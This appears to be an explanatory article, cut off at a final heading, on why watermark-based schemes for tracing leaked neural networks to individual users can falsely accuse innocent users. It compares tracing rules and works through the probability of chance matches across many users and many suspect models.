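# False positives when tracing leaked models: why models without watermarks get attributed to users

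## What is model tracing, and what counts as a false positive?

Model tracing is the practice of working out which recipient of a neural network leaked it. A developer who supplies one network to many users makes a different small change to each user's copy, called a user-specific watermark, and records which user received which watermark. If a similar-looking model later turns up in someone else's product, the developer tests this suspect model for each recorded watermark and attributes it to the user whose watermark matches. A model with none of this developer's user-specific watermarks is called an unwatermarked model. A false positive occurs when the test attributes a suspect model to the wrong user, or attributes an unwatermarked model to any user.

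Researchers disagree on the vocabulary. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses "fingerprint" for the identifier that distinguishes one user's copy from the others. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, note that the word more often means a property that a trained network has without anyone putting it there. They prefer "traitor tracing", a term from older work on cryptography and digital watermarking.

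Developers want to know who leaked a model, as well as prove that it is theirs, because models are expensive and many people could leak them. In *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) cite a cost of about $600,000 for training the image generator Stable Diffusion. They also point out that phones and laptops now hold whole models, so many people could extract and resell one. Their scheme gives each copy a 28-bit signature, enough to distinguish more than 268 million users.

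### One leak from start to finish

Suppose a company has trained a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and horse, and licenses it to ten users, numbered 0 to 9. Before delivery, the company trains each copy a little further on 100 handwritten images of one digit, which are unrelated to the task. User 3's copy learns to output "cat" for handwritten threes, user 7's copy learns to output "horse" for handwritten sevens, and so on. The ten copies behave almost alike on ordinary photographs. *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme, TraMark, built in much this way, with ten users and 100 digit images for each.

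Months later the company finds a phone app that sorts photographs suspiciously well. It cannot open the app's model, so it sends the app all 1,000 digit images. For each user, it counts how many of that user's 100 images get the output it had trained into that user's copy. The count is around 10 for nine of the users, roughly what random guessing among ten classes would give, and 96 for user 3. The company had decided beforehand that 90 or more is a match, so it names user 3. These counts are invented, but Xu and colleagues expect a watermarked copy to make random guesses on other users' images.

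Now suppose the app's maker never used any of the ten copies and trained a classifier from scratch. The correct result is that no user matches, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. The app's model has to output some class for every handwritten seven, and if that class is "horse" for 92 of the 100, the company wrongly accuses user 7.

### Federated learning

The users in this example only receive a model, but in most of the tracing literature they also help to train it through federated learning. This method lets organisations such as hospitals or banks train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to the users. Each user trains it on private data and sends back the changed weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. The server averages the weights, usually giving more influence to users with more data, and sends out the result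 as the next round's model. This repeats until the model stops improving. *FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest user who follows the whole procedure faithfully but can save a copy at any point in training to sell later.

Ordinary federated learning gives everyone the same model, so the server has to add the watermarks after averaging, and the next round's averaging tends to blend them together. Xu and colleagues avoid this by reserving 1% of the weights for the watermark and leaving those weights out of the average. The server may also have no data for the task, so many schemes use artificial patterns or unrelated pictures as test inputs.

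### Two carriers for a watermark

One place to put a user-specific watermark is in the weights. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how to store a string of bits there. The owner picks a layer, averages its filters into a single list of numbers $w$, and draws a secret table of random numbers $X$ with one row for each bit. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies every number in $w$ by the corresponding number in row $j$, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

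$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } b_j = 0.$$

The owner writes the string by adding a penalty to the training objective that pushes each sum to the correct side of zero. This had little effect on the network's error, which was 7.97% on a standard set of test images with 256 bits in one layer and 8.04% without a watermark. Uchida and colleagues noted that an owner could give each recipient an individual watermark. Shao and colleagues later did so in federated learning, with a 128-bit string and a separate secret table for each of up to 50 users.

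The formula returns a 0 or a 1 for any list of numbers of the right length, so an unwatermarked model also yields a complete string. The developer can't tell from the string alone that it is meaningless, and can only check how closely it matches the users' strings.

Reading a suspect model's weights requires having its file, which researchers call white-box access. A thief who runs the model behind an app or a paid service does not provide that access. Black-box tracing needs only the model's outputs. Its carrier is a trigger set, a group of inputs for which the developer has trained the copy to give chosen outputs. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) describes this method for classifiers. The owner deliberately assigns wrong labels to a small set of inputs, then trains the network until it reliably makes exactly those mistakes while still classifying all other inputs correctly.

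A trigger set shows only that the watermark is present, so developers have to make some part of it different for each user. In the handwritten digits example above, both the images and the outputs differ. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues show the same 250 images to every copy and give each user a different random list of labels, which cuts the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues use one trigger pattern for each bit of the signature, and the bit is 1 if the pattern produces its preset output. For language models, *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a trigger word from each user's digital signature, and only that user's copy gives a preset output when a sentence contains the word.

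### Match scores and thresholds

Whatever the carrier, the test ends in a match score for each user, a number for how well the suspect model agrees with that user's watermark. With a trigger set of $t$ inputs, the natural score for user $k$ is the share of inputs that produce user $k$'s preset output:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{\text{number of inputs that give user } k\text{'s output}}{t}.$$

With a bit string, the developer can count the bits that match. Shao and colleagues object that two users can easily tie because this count is a whole number. They instead use the sums from which the bits are derived, reverse the sign of a sum wherever the user's bit is negative, cap each value and add them up. The result is continuous, so exact ties are unlikely.

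The threshold is the score at which the developer treats agreement as a match. Zhao and colleagues use 90%. (Some rules have no threshold and choose the user with the highest score.) A threshold of 100% would be useless because a thief can weaken the watermark by fine-tuning the model (training it further on other data) or pruning it (deleting the weights that matter least). In one test, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on a single user's unbalanced data, and agreement on a trigger set common to all copies fell to nearly 60%. They still regard that as enough to prove ownership. But lowering the threshold to detect weakened watermarks also makes it easier for unwatermarked models to reach.

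Xu and colleagues also report the gap between a copy's score on its own user's triggers and its average score on other users' triggers. A wide gap is good evidence that the users' watermarks differ. But the gap is calculated only from watermarked copies, so it doesn't show how an unwatermarked model would score.

### Four ways for the test to go wrong

The accusation of user 7 in the example is a wrong-model error because the suspect model was not a leaked watermarked copy. In a wrong-user error, a watermarked copy did leak, but the company accuses the wrong user. Suppose user 3 sells a copy to someone who fine-tunes it, and the fine-tuning happens to lower the score for user 3 to 70 and raise the score for user 5 to 91. The company then accuses user 5. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the errors "wrong model" and "wrong data-owner", and measure the two rates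 separately.

Wrong-user and wrong-model errors need different experiments. To measure wrong-user errors, a researcher leaks watermarked copies and checks whether each is traced to the right user. To measure wrong-model errors, the researcher has to test models that carry no watermark. Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of error when a paper reports a single rate. *FedOT* (2026), which presents a scheme for image generators, tested 1,000 generated images from each of five users' copies. It traced 98.12% of them to the right user and reported the remaining 1.88% as the "false accusation rate". Because every image came from a watermarked copy, that figure covers only wrong-user errors, and the rate of wrong-model errors remains unknown.

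A watermark collision occurs when one model passes more than one user's test, such as when user 3's leaked copy scores 96 for user 3 and 93 for user 8. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, two users' watermarks collide if their copies' outputs on either user's triggers differ, on average, by no more than a set amount. A collision becomes a wrong-user error only if the company picks the wrong user, here user 8. Under the rule in *EmbTracker*, the company avoids this error by naming nobody when two users pass. An unwatermarked model can also pass two users' tests, but the formal definition covers only watermarked copies.

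The remaining error is a missed leak, or false negative. Suppose user 3 leaks a copy and fine-tuning lowers user 3's score to 80. If no other user reaches 90, the company concludes that nobody is responsible. Missed leaks are more likely when leakers merge their copies. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues averaged two users' copies from round 250 of a 1,500-round training run. On one of their two networks, the trigger set from the end of training identified neither user in any of 100 trials. The early copies were already accurate enough to be worth stealing, at 86.5% compared with 87.6% at the end of training.

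Researchers in this field tolerate missing a leaker far more than accusing an innocent user. According to Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, work on traitor tracing often accepts a miss rate of about one half, because an even chance of being caught is thought to deter most people. Their own default setting allows a one-in-a-million probability of a false accusation.

### Which unwatermarked models reach the test

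The simplest case is a network that someone else trained independently. It may still resemble the developer's, since many teams use the same public datasets and the same few designs. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested 250 such models, all with the same design as the watermarked copies, because they expected a shared design to make accidental matches most likely.

A suspect model may also be built on the same public model as the developer's. Zhao and colleagues start from public language models such as BERT and Llama-2-7B, and their users train only small add-on modules, leaving most of the network unchanged. A competitor who downloads Llama-2-7B and trains it the same way ends up with a model that shares most of its weights with the developer's, without ever having had a watermarked copy.

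The developer's own early copies can also lack a watermark. TraMark adds none during the first half of the training rounds, because the server needs that time to find out which weights matter least. In a run of 100 rounds, any model a user saves during the first 50 is unwatermarked. With unevenly distributed data, Xu and colleagues measured an average accuracy 4.65 percentage points higher with this delay than without it. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues nevertheless criticise schemes that wait until the model is nearly finished, and they require the watermark to be embedded as fast as the model becomes useful.

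The developer is right to recognise a leaked early copy as its own, but no watermark connects that copy to any user. If the test identifies a user, the match is due to chance. This is a wrong-model error even if that user did leak the copy.

### Two definitions of tracing

Shao et al. and Zhao et al. both define tracing as a function that takes a suspect model $\tilde{M}$ and returns a result. Both use $\text{att}(M_k)$ for the set of all models that a thief could make from user $k$'s copy by methods such as fine-tuning and pruning. Their definitions differ for models that don't come from any user's copy.

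| | Shao and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $\tilde{M}$ is in $\text{att}(M_k)$ | returns $k$ | returns $k$ |
| $\tilde{M}$ comes from no user's copy | not defined | returns "False" |
| Place of the negative result | a separate ownership check, run first | the tracing function itself |

The 2022 definition deliberately gives the tracing function no value that means "nobody", because Shao and colleagues check ownership before they trace. The check uses a trigger set common to all copies and returns "True" or "False", and tracing starts only after a "True". This works as long as the check is right. If an unwatermarked model passes the check, the tracing function will still output some user's number.

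Zhao and colleagues include the negative result in the definition, which requires "False" for a model without a watermark, and they list a low misidentification rate for such models among their goals. However, a developer cannot observe whether a suspect model belongs to $\text{att}(M_k)$ and has to rely on a score. If an unwatermarked model scores high enough for one user, tracing returns that user's number instead of "False".

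## Why do some tracing rules name a user whatever model they are given?

Some tracing rules cannot return "nobody". The developer works out a match score for every user and accuses the user with the highest one:

$$\text{accused user} = \arg\max_k \ \text{score}_k,$$

where $\arg\max_k$ stands for the value of $k$ that gives the largest score. Every list of numbers has a largest entry, so the developer always ends up with a name, even if all the scores are poor.

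Naming the user with the highest score can identify the leaker of a watermarked copy even after a thief has damaged the watermark enough to push the leaker's score below a fixed threshold, because that score usually stays well above everyone else's. Shao and colleagues tested this by writing a new random fingerprint over the one already in each copy. With unevenly distributed data, the median score fell from above 0.85 to around 0.7, but the highest score still identified the right user for every copy.

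### How FedTracker scores a suspect model

FedTracker, the scheme by Shao and colleagues, is a clear example of the rule. It works in four steps:

1. Before training starts, the server creates a secret table of random numbers $A_k$ for each user $k$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also gives each user a fingerprint of 128 bits, written as $+1$ and $-1$. A search algorithm picks the fingerprints so that even the two most similar ones differ in as many places as possible.
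2. In every training round, the server writes each user's fingerprint into that user's copy. It uses the scale factors of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. If $w$ is the list of these factors, each bit $j$ has a sum $b_{kj} = \sum_i A_{k,ji}\,w_i$. The server adjusts $w$ until the sums have the same signs as the fingerprint bits $f_{kj}$, preferably with a margin of at least $\delta$.
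3. When a suspect model turns up, the developer reads its scale factors, recalculates the sums with every user's table, and computes the Fingerprint Similarity Score:

$$\text{FSS}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{128} \min(\delta,\ b_{kj} f_{kj}).$$

4. The developer accuses the user with the highest score.

A sum with the right sign raises the score by at most $\delta$, and a sum with the wrong sign lowers it without limit.

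The obvious alternative to the similarity score is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two bit strings differ. Shao and colleagues compared the two measures on four networks, each with 10, 20, 30 and 50 users. Both measures traced every copy to the right user in 14 of the 16 combinations. The Hamming distance did slightly worse for VGG-16 with 20 users, tracing 90% of the copies. For ResNet-18 with 30 users, it traced only 7 of the 30 copies (23.3%), while the similarity score traced all of them.

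Shao and colleagues blame rounding, which can leave two users tied. That explanation seems incomplete, because a copy that matches its own user on most of 128 bits should not tie with other users, whom it matches on about half. The problem also disappeared when the same network had 50 users. The comparison is about telling watermarked copies apart, but both measures return a user even for an unwatermarked model.

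### Ten users and a model that none of them leaked

Suppose a developer has ten users with 128-bit fingerprints, and the suspect model is a stranger's work. Its scale factors have no connection with the secret tables, so each sum is as likely to be positive as negative. Each bit therefore agrees with a user's fingerprint with probability one half, like a coin flip. The expected agreement is 64 bits for every user, with a standard deviation of

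$$\sqrt{128 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} \approx 5.7.$$

Some users will score above 64 bits by luck. The best of ten averages about 73 bits, or 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives invented but typical results for this model and for a copy that user 3 leaked.

| User | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits matched by the stranger's model | 61 | 66 | 58 | 70 | 64 | 73 | 55 | 68 | 62 | 63 |
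| Bits matched by user 3's leaked copy | 67 | 59 | 65 | 121 | 70 | 62 | 64 | 57 | 71 | 66 |

The developer accuses user 5 in the first case and user 3 in the second. But user 5's score of 73 is only 1.6 standard deviations above 64, which is ordinary for the highest of ten scores, while user 3's score of 121 is about ten standard deviations above 64. The scores are enough to distinguish a user who scored highest by chance from a leaker, but the highest-score rule uses only their order.

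Longer fingerprints don't prevent false accusations. Using 512 bits widens the gap between a stranger's model and a genuine copy, but the developer still accuses the user whose fingerprint matches best. Adding users slightly raises the best match for a stranger's model, which is about 77 bits with 50 users, the number in FedTracker's default setting.

A stranger's model has an expected Fingerprint Similarity Score below zero, because positive and negative products are equally likely but the cap at $\delta$ reduces only the positive ones. All ten users can therefore have negative scores, and the developer would then accuse the one with the least negative score. By contrast, the lowest score Shao and colleagues report for a copy and its own user, before any attack, is above 0.80.

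### The same rule in other schemes

*Who Leaked the Model?* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule in a scheme called Decodable Unique Watermarking (DUW). Each user has a secret key, a string of zeros with a single 1 in that user's position. An encoder, a separate neural network, hides the key in a set of images unrelated to the model's task. The server replaces the last layer of the user's copy with a secret decoder, trains the copy until the decoder recovers the key from these images, and then puts the original layer back.

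To trace a suspect model, the developer reattaches the decoder and tests each user's images. The watermark success rate is the share of a user's images that decode to that user's key, and the developer accuses the user with the highest rate. A leaked copy typically has a rate of almost 100% for its own user and almost zero for the others. An unrelated model might have a rate of 4% for one user and less for the rest, and the rule would still name the user with 4% because that rate is the highest.

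Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use a variant for language models, with prompts and unusual responses instead of images. They train each copy on a random selection of prompt-response pairs. Whenever the suspect model gives one of the responses, every copy trained on that pair gets a point, and the rule names the copy with the most points. One of their tests had 2,048 copies, and each pair had a 24.3% chance of being in any given copy. If an unrelated model happened to give just one of these responses, about 500 copies would tie for first place. They prove that, with enough pairs, the rule finds at least one member of a group of leakers, but the proof assumes that there was a leak. Their bound on false positives applies to a separate claim of ownership.

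### Does an ownership check protect innocent users?

Shao and colleagues address this problem with an ownership check on the common trigger set, which is supposed to rule out a stranger's model before the developer compares users' scores.

The reply is correct, but it means that only the check for a watermark prevents false accusations. Let $q$ be the probability that an unwatermarked model passes the check. Every model that passes leads to an accusation, so the false accusation rate for unwatermarked models is also $q$. If $q = 0.02$, then 2 in 100 unwatermarked models lead to an accusation, however long the fingerprints are. If the developer skips the check, all of them do.

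A developer could easily skip the ownership check, even though it is the only protection FedTracker gives innocent users. Tracing requires access to the suspect model's weights. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues explain that some schemes therefore watermark the model's outputs, so that proof of ownership might persuade someone to grant that access. When anyone can download the suspect model, the developer already has the weights and may see no reason for the check.

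The check can also make mistakes. Shao and colleagues do not give a value for its threshold, but they treat an accuracy of 52% on the trigger set as sufficient after heavy pruning. That looks safe if unrelated models score near the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Their experiments did not test this, because they ran the check only on watermarked models.

A user can be falsely accused even when the ownership check gives the correct result. In each round, FedTracker's server adds the common trigger set to the averaged model before it makes the users' copies and adds their fingerprints. If a hacker steals this averaged model from the server, it correctly passes the ownership check because it belongs to the developer. But it contains at most a blend of many users' fingerprints, left over from averaging, and the highest-score rule still names one user. The check shows that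 the model came from the developer, but accusing a user also requires evidence that this user had the model.

A strict threshold for the check can also rule out real leaks. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, pruning 10% of the batch normalisation layers cut accuracy on the common trigger set from 84% to 47%. The model's accuracy on its actual task fell much less, from 83.7% to 77.6%, and the similarity score for the right user stayed at 0.87. With a threshold of 50%, the developer would have dropped the case despite strong evidence against the leaker.

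Yu and colleagues call FedTracker's two steps redundant and want one watermark to both verify ownership and trace the leaker. They say the developer has verified ownership, with no watermark collision, if the true leaker's success rate is above a threshold $\sigma$ and every other user's is below it. But the developer doesn't know who the true leaker is, and for a stranger's model there isn't one. The tracing formula doesn't contain $\sigma$.

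The sensible way to apply their condition is to accuse the top user only if that user's rate is above $\sigma$. This would protect users from being accused over a model whose best rate is 4%. But ownership and tracing would then depend on the same evidence, so an unwatermarked model that matched one user by accident would pass both tests. A separate ownership check is therefore less redundant than Yu and colleagues suggest, if the developer also sets a minimum score for tracing. An unwatermarked model would then have to pass two different tests, one on the common trigger set and one on a user's own watermark.

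Yu and colleagues also added a common trigger set to DUW, for cases where the developer can only query the suspect model. The copies gave the preset output for 98.8% of the common triggers, and tracing remained 100% accurate, so the two kinds of evidence can be combined.

### Rules that can name nobody

The simplest fix is to require a minimum score. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues add up evidence for or against each user as they query the suspect model. They calculate a threshold from the false positive rate they are willing to accept and accuse only users whose total exceeds it, so they accuse nobody if every total is too low.

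An earlier scheme can also clear a model before the queries run out. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) applies a sequential probability ratio test. After each query, the test compares how likely the results so far would be for a leaked copy and for an innocent model, and it stops once one explanation is sufficiently more likely. Clearing an innocent model took 301 queries on average with one setting of the scheme and 226 with another. But according to *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024), the developer must model the scores experimentally beforehand, which the simpler accusation threshold does not require.

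A developer can't simply reuse another scheme's threshold, though. Zhao and colleagues compared their language-model scheme, EmbTracker, with FedTracker on 11 datasets, each divided among the users in two ways. They required a score of 90% from both schemes. FedTracker's average score was below 90% in 11 of the 22 cases, mostly by two or three percentage points, probably because its server stops writing a fingerprint once the score passes a set level, which was 85% here. That level is high enough for a rule that names the user with the highest score. A lower threshold would have accepted these copies and could still have rejected a stranger's model, whose expected score is below zero.

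EmbTracker's own rule has an extra condition. The developer accuses user $k$ only if

$$\text{rate}_k \ge \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \text{rate}_i < \gamma \ \text{ for every other user } i,$$

where $\text{rate}_k$ is user $k$'s match score and $\gamma$ is the 90% threshold. In all other cases, the result is "False".

The threshold prevents a false accusation when a stranger's model scores poorly for every user, and requiring a single match prevents one when the model scores highly for every user. The second case is realistic because all of EmbTracker's users have the same preset output, which is always class 1 on classification tasks. If a stranger's model puts nearly every test sentence in class 1, with or without a trigger word, it passes all ten users' tests. A developer using the highest-score rule would then accuse one of the ten, perhaps because just one more of that user's test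 sentences was put in class 1, while a developer using Zhao and colleagues' rule would accuse nobody.

The single-match condition rarely prevents false accusations caused by isolated coincidences. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing each of ten users' tests, independently. Out of 1,000 such models, an average of 9.96 would pass at least one test and 9.91 would pass exactly one, so the condition would prevent only about one false accusation in 200. An isolated match could also result from the ordinary meaning of a trigger word. EmbTracker picks each trigger word by scrambling the user's digital signature into a position in the model's vocabulary, so one user might be given a word like "superb". On film reviews, where class 1 means a positive review, that word could push an unrelated classifier towards class 1 for that user alone, though a single word would probably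 not be enough to reach 90%.

Some wrong-user errors also get through, such as when fine-tuning pushes the leaker's score below the threshold and one innocent user's score above it. If two users merge their copies and both trigger words still work, both users pass, so the condition gives the result "False" even though both are responsible. Zhao and colleagues assume that leakers do not work together.

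### What a 100% traceability rate measures

Shao and colleagues report a traceability rate of 100% for FedTracker in all their experiments. They calculate it by taking each of the $K$ users' copies in turn and checking whether the highest score belongs to the user who received it:

$$\text{traceability rate} = \frac{\text{number of copies traced to the right user}}{K}.$$

The traceability rate is calculated only on models that carry a user's watermark, so it doesn't penalize a rule that always names someone. Suppose two developers use FedTracker's scores without an ownership check. One always accuses the user with the highest score, and the other does so only if that score is above 0.5. If every user's copy scores at least 0.80 for that user and lower for everyone else, both developers have a traceability rate of 100%. But given 1,000 unrelated models without watermarks, the first would make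 1,000 false accusations, and the second might make none.

The same limitation applies to the "tracking accuracy" of Yu and colleagues, the share of users' own models that they trace correctly. It was 100% on all three of their benchmarks and stayed there with 600 users, even though the average success rate had fallen to 73%. This is strong evidence that DUW can tell one user's copy from another's. The rule used by Zhao and colleagues can return "False", but their reported scores come from watermarked copies, each tested with its own user's triggers and with other users' triggers, so they don't measure how often the rule returns "False" when it should.

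A test on unwatermarked models would fill this gap if it covered the whole procedure, including any ownership check. The test is unnecessary for the highest-score rule on its own, because that rule names a user for every unwatermarked model.

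## How often does chance alone produce a match?

If the tracing rule uses a threshold, an unwatermarked model leads to an accusation only when its score for some user happens to be high enough. When the watermark is a string of bits, the developer can calculate how often to expect this before testing any models. The calculation is the same as finding the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 28 times in 32 flips, and then the probability that at least one person in a crowd gets that result when each person flips a coin 32 times.

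### One user

Suppose each watermark has $n$ bits, and the developer accuses a user if at least $\tau$ of them match the bits read from the suspect model. The calculation assumes that each bit of an unwatermarked model matches the user's bit with probability one half, and that the bits are independent, so a match in one place makes a match elsewhere no more or less likely. (Real models often break this assumption and then match more often than the calculation predicts.) All $2^n$ patterns of matches and mismatches are then equally likely, and $\binom{n}{i}$ of them contain exactly $i$ matches. Adding up the patterns that reach the threshold gives the per-user false match rate, the probability that an unwatermarked model passes the test for one given user:

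$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=\tau}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

When a model has no watermark, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and $p$ is the probability that this number is at or above the threshold. A score's distribution when there is nothing to find is called its null distribution.

With a 32-bit watermark and a threshold of 28 matching bits, a model passes if it has at most four mismatches. One pattern has no mismatches, 32 have one, 496 have two, 4,960 have three and 35,960 have four, so 41,449 of the 4,294,967,296 possible patterns pass. The per-user false match rate is therefore about $9.65 \times 10^{-6}$, or 1 in 104,000.

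For a trigger set, the chance of a match on each input is lower. If the suspect model sorts images into $K$ classes and picks among them at random, each of the $t$ triggers gives the user's preset output with probability $1/K$:

$$p = \sum_{i=\tau}^{t}\binom{t}{i}\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{t-i}.$$

*DeepTracer* (2025), which presents a scheme for tracing stolen classifiers, uses this sum for a related kind of false positive, in which images that someone else created happen to trigger a model's watermark. With 2,000 images and ten classes, about 200 should land in the target class by chance. The threshold was 20%, or 400 images, and the sum gives a probability below $10^{-38}$ of reaching it by chance.

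In the photo app example, the formula gives a stranger's model a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-78}$ of reaching the threshold of 90 for user 7. Such a tiny number is suspect because it depends on treating 100 pictures of the same digit as 100 unrelated guesses.

### Many users

The developer compares the suspect model with every user on file, and each comparison is another opportunity for a coincidence. If the $N$ tests are independent, an unwatermarked model fails all of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. The overall false accusation rate, the probability that it passes at least one, is

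$$P = 1-(1-p)^N \approx Np,$$

where the approximation is good as long as $Np$ is small.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, applied this formula to user-specific copies of an image generator. They fine-tune the last part of each copy so that every picture it produces contains the user's 48-bit signature, which lets the developer trace a copy from a single picture. They use the formula in reverse, choosing the error rate first and then looking for a threshold that achieves it. For an overall rate of one in a million, they require 41 matching bits with one user on file and 44 with 1,000 users. (The threshold used by Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues needs a different calculation.)

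With the 32-bit watermark and a threshold of 28, the overall rate is 0.96% for 1,000 users. For 100,000 users it is 62%, so most unwatermarked models would lead the developer to accuse someone, even though each user's risk is still only 1 in 104,000. The approximation no longer holds at this size because $Np$ is 0.965.

Raising the threshold to 31 leaves only 33 passing patterns: the perfect match and the 32 with one mismatch. The per-user rate falls to $7.7 \times 10^{-9}$, and the overall rate falls to about 1 in 130,000 for 1,000 users and 1 in 1,300 for 100,000.

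An off-by-one error at the threshold can make the calculated false positive rate much too low. Fernandez and colleagues flag a picture when at least $\tau$ bits match, but their printed formula for the per-user rate counts only cases with more than $\tau$ matches. *Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later watermarking scheme for image generators, has the same mismatch. The thresholds of 41 and 44 are correct for the "at least" rule. But a developer who put 28 into the printed formula would leave out the 35,960 patterns with exactly 28 matches and get a rate about 7.5 times too low.

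### When the users' tests are not independent

The exact formula requires the tests for different users to be independent, and they often aren't, because the developer compares the same extracted string with every watermark on file. $Np$ is still an upper bound, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. To use this bound, the developer only needs the right value of $p$ for each user.

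The bound is exact when no model can match two users. This happens at a threshold of 28 if the developer chooses 1,000 watermarks so that any two differ in at least nine of their 32 places, because a string within four mismatches of one watermark is then at least five mismatches from every other. The match probabilities then add up to an overall rate of $Np$, or 0.965% instead of 0.960%, a negligible difference. Spreading the watermarks apart therefore helps the developer tell one leaker from another, but it doesn't protect users from being matched to a stranger's model.

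The difference matters more when the watermarks are short relative to the number of users. If a developer handed out every possible 28-bit signature in the scheme by Zhang and colleagues, any string read from an unrelated model would exactly match some user's signature, so even a threshold of 28 out of 28 would always lead to an accusation. $Np$ correctly gives a rate of 100%, while the formula for independent tests gives 63%.

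*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) traces pictures made through an online service. Users of the service never receive a model, but the statistics are the same. The paper proves a version of the exact formula as an upper bound, replacing the probability of one half with $0.5+\gamma$ to allow for some bias in the extracted bits. The proof requires watermarks to be selected independently, but the paper's method gives each new user a watermark as different as possible from the existing ones, so the selections aren't independent.

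They also prove a bound for watermarks that are not independent, which they describe as loose. In the 32-bit example, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, if another user's watermark shares 24 bits with the one the developer drew at random. $Np$ is more useful in this case, provided that the per-user rate includes the bias.

### Many suspect models

Testing more models also increases the number of false matches. Suppose a developer with 1,000 users on file screens 1,000 suspect models, using 32 bits and a threshold of 28. Ten of the models are leaked copies, and the test traces a leaked copy to the right user 95% of the time. The other 990 are unwatermarked, and each has a 0.0096 chance of matching at least one user. On average, the developer makes 9.5 correct accusations and $990 \times 0.0096 \approx 9.5$ false ones.

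An accused user is therefore as likely to be innocent as guilty, even though fewer than 1% of unwatermarked models lead to an accusation. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked models that lead to an accusation, while the probability that an accused user is innocent is the share of accusations that are false.

An unrelated model has a 1-in-104,000 chance of matching a particular user's watermark. The screening compared 990 unwatermarked models with 1,000 users each, so the developer should expect nine or ten coincidental matches among the 990,000 comparisons. A developer could easily mislead a court, or itself, by quoting only the 1-in-104,000 figure, even though that figure is correct for each false accusation.

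Let $\pi$ be the share of suspect models that are real leaks and $d$ the share of real leaks that the test traces correctly. Leaving aside the few leaks that the test traces to the wrong user, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{innocent} \mid \text{accused}) = \frac{(1-\pi)P}{(1-\pi)P + \pi d}.$$

With $\pi = 0.01$, the probability is 50%, as in the example. If the developer tests only models that already look suspicious, and half of them are real leaks, the probability drops to 1%. If it tests everything it can download, and only one model in 1,000 is a leak, the probability rises to 91%. The watermark and the threshold are the same in all three cases, so an accusation is hard to judge without knowing how the developer found the model and how many others it tested.

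A developer planning a large search can include the number of models in the calculation. By the same bound as before, the chance of at least one false accusation is at most $p$ times the number of comparisons. For 990,000 comparisons, a threshold of 31 keeps this chance below 0.8%, while a threshold of 28 makes at least one false accusation almost certain.

### How many bits are enough?

The probability of a coincidental match falls rapidly as watermarks get longer. The next table keeps the threshold at seven eighths of the bits, as in the 32-bit example, and shows how many users a developer can have before the overall false accusation rate reaches 1%.

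| Bits | Matches required | Per-user false match rate | Users at an overall rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28 | $9.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,000 |
| 40 | 35 | $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 14,500 |
| 48 | 42 | $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 199,000 |
| 56 | 49 | $3.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2.7 million |
| 64 | 56 | $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | 36 million |

Eight more bits allow about 14 times as many users. The reason is that $p$ shrinks exponentially with the length of the watermark. If the threshold is a fixed share $s$ of the bits, with $s$ above one half, a standard result called the Chernoff bound gives

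$$p \le 2^{-n(1-H(s))}, \qquad H(s) = -s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s).$$

To keep $Np$ below a chosen rate $\alpha$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\log_2(N/\alpha)}{1-H(s)}.$$

The number of users appears only inside a logarithm. At $s = 7/8$, the denominator is 0.456, so ten times as many users require about seven more bits. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller also requires about seven more bits. Lowering the share $s$ has a larger effect. At $s = 3/4$, the denominator falls to 0.189, and ten times as many users require nearly 18 more bits.

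Large language models can hold far longer watermarks than this. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) rearrange a model's weights without changing its output, for example by reordering the neurons in a layer. The developer chooses one of 256 arrangements at each of many points in the network, and each choice stores one byte. To read the watermark, the developer compares the suspect model's weights with the original's.

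One paper uses the formula for $N$ users with bytes instead of bits. A random model matches a given byte with probability 1/256, so it should match an average of 0.25 bytes in a 64-byte watermark. A copy that has lost half its bytes still stands out, since the reported probabilities of a random model matching as many are below $10^{-60}$. Every byte survived ordinary fine-tuning in the one copy of the language model LLaMA that was tested. But a user who knows the method can rearrange the weights again without harming the model, and a longer watermark doesn't protect against this.

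### The cost in missed leaks

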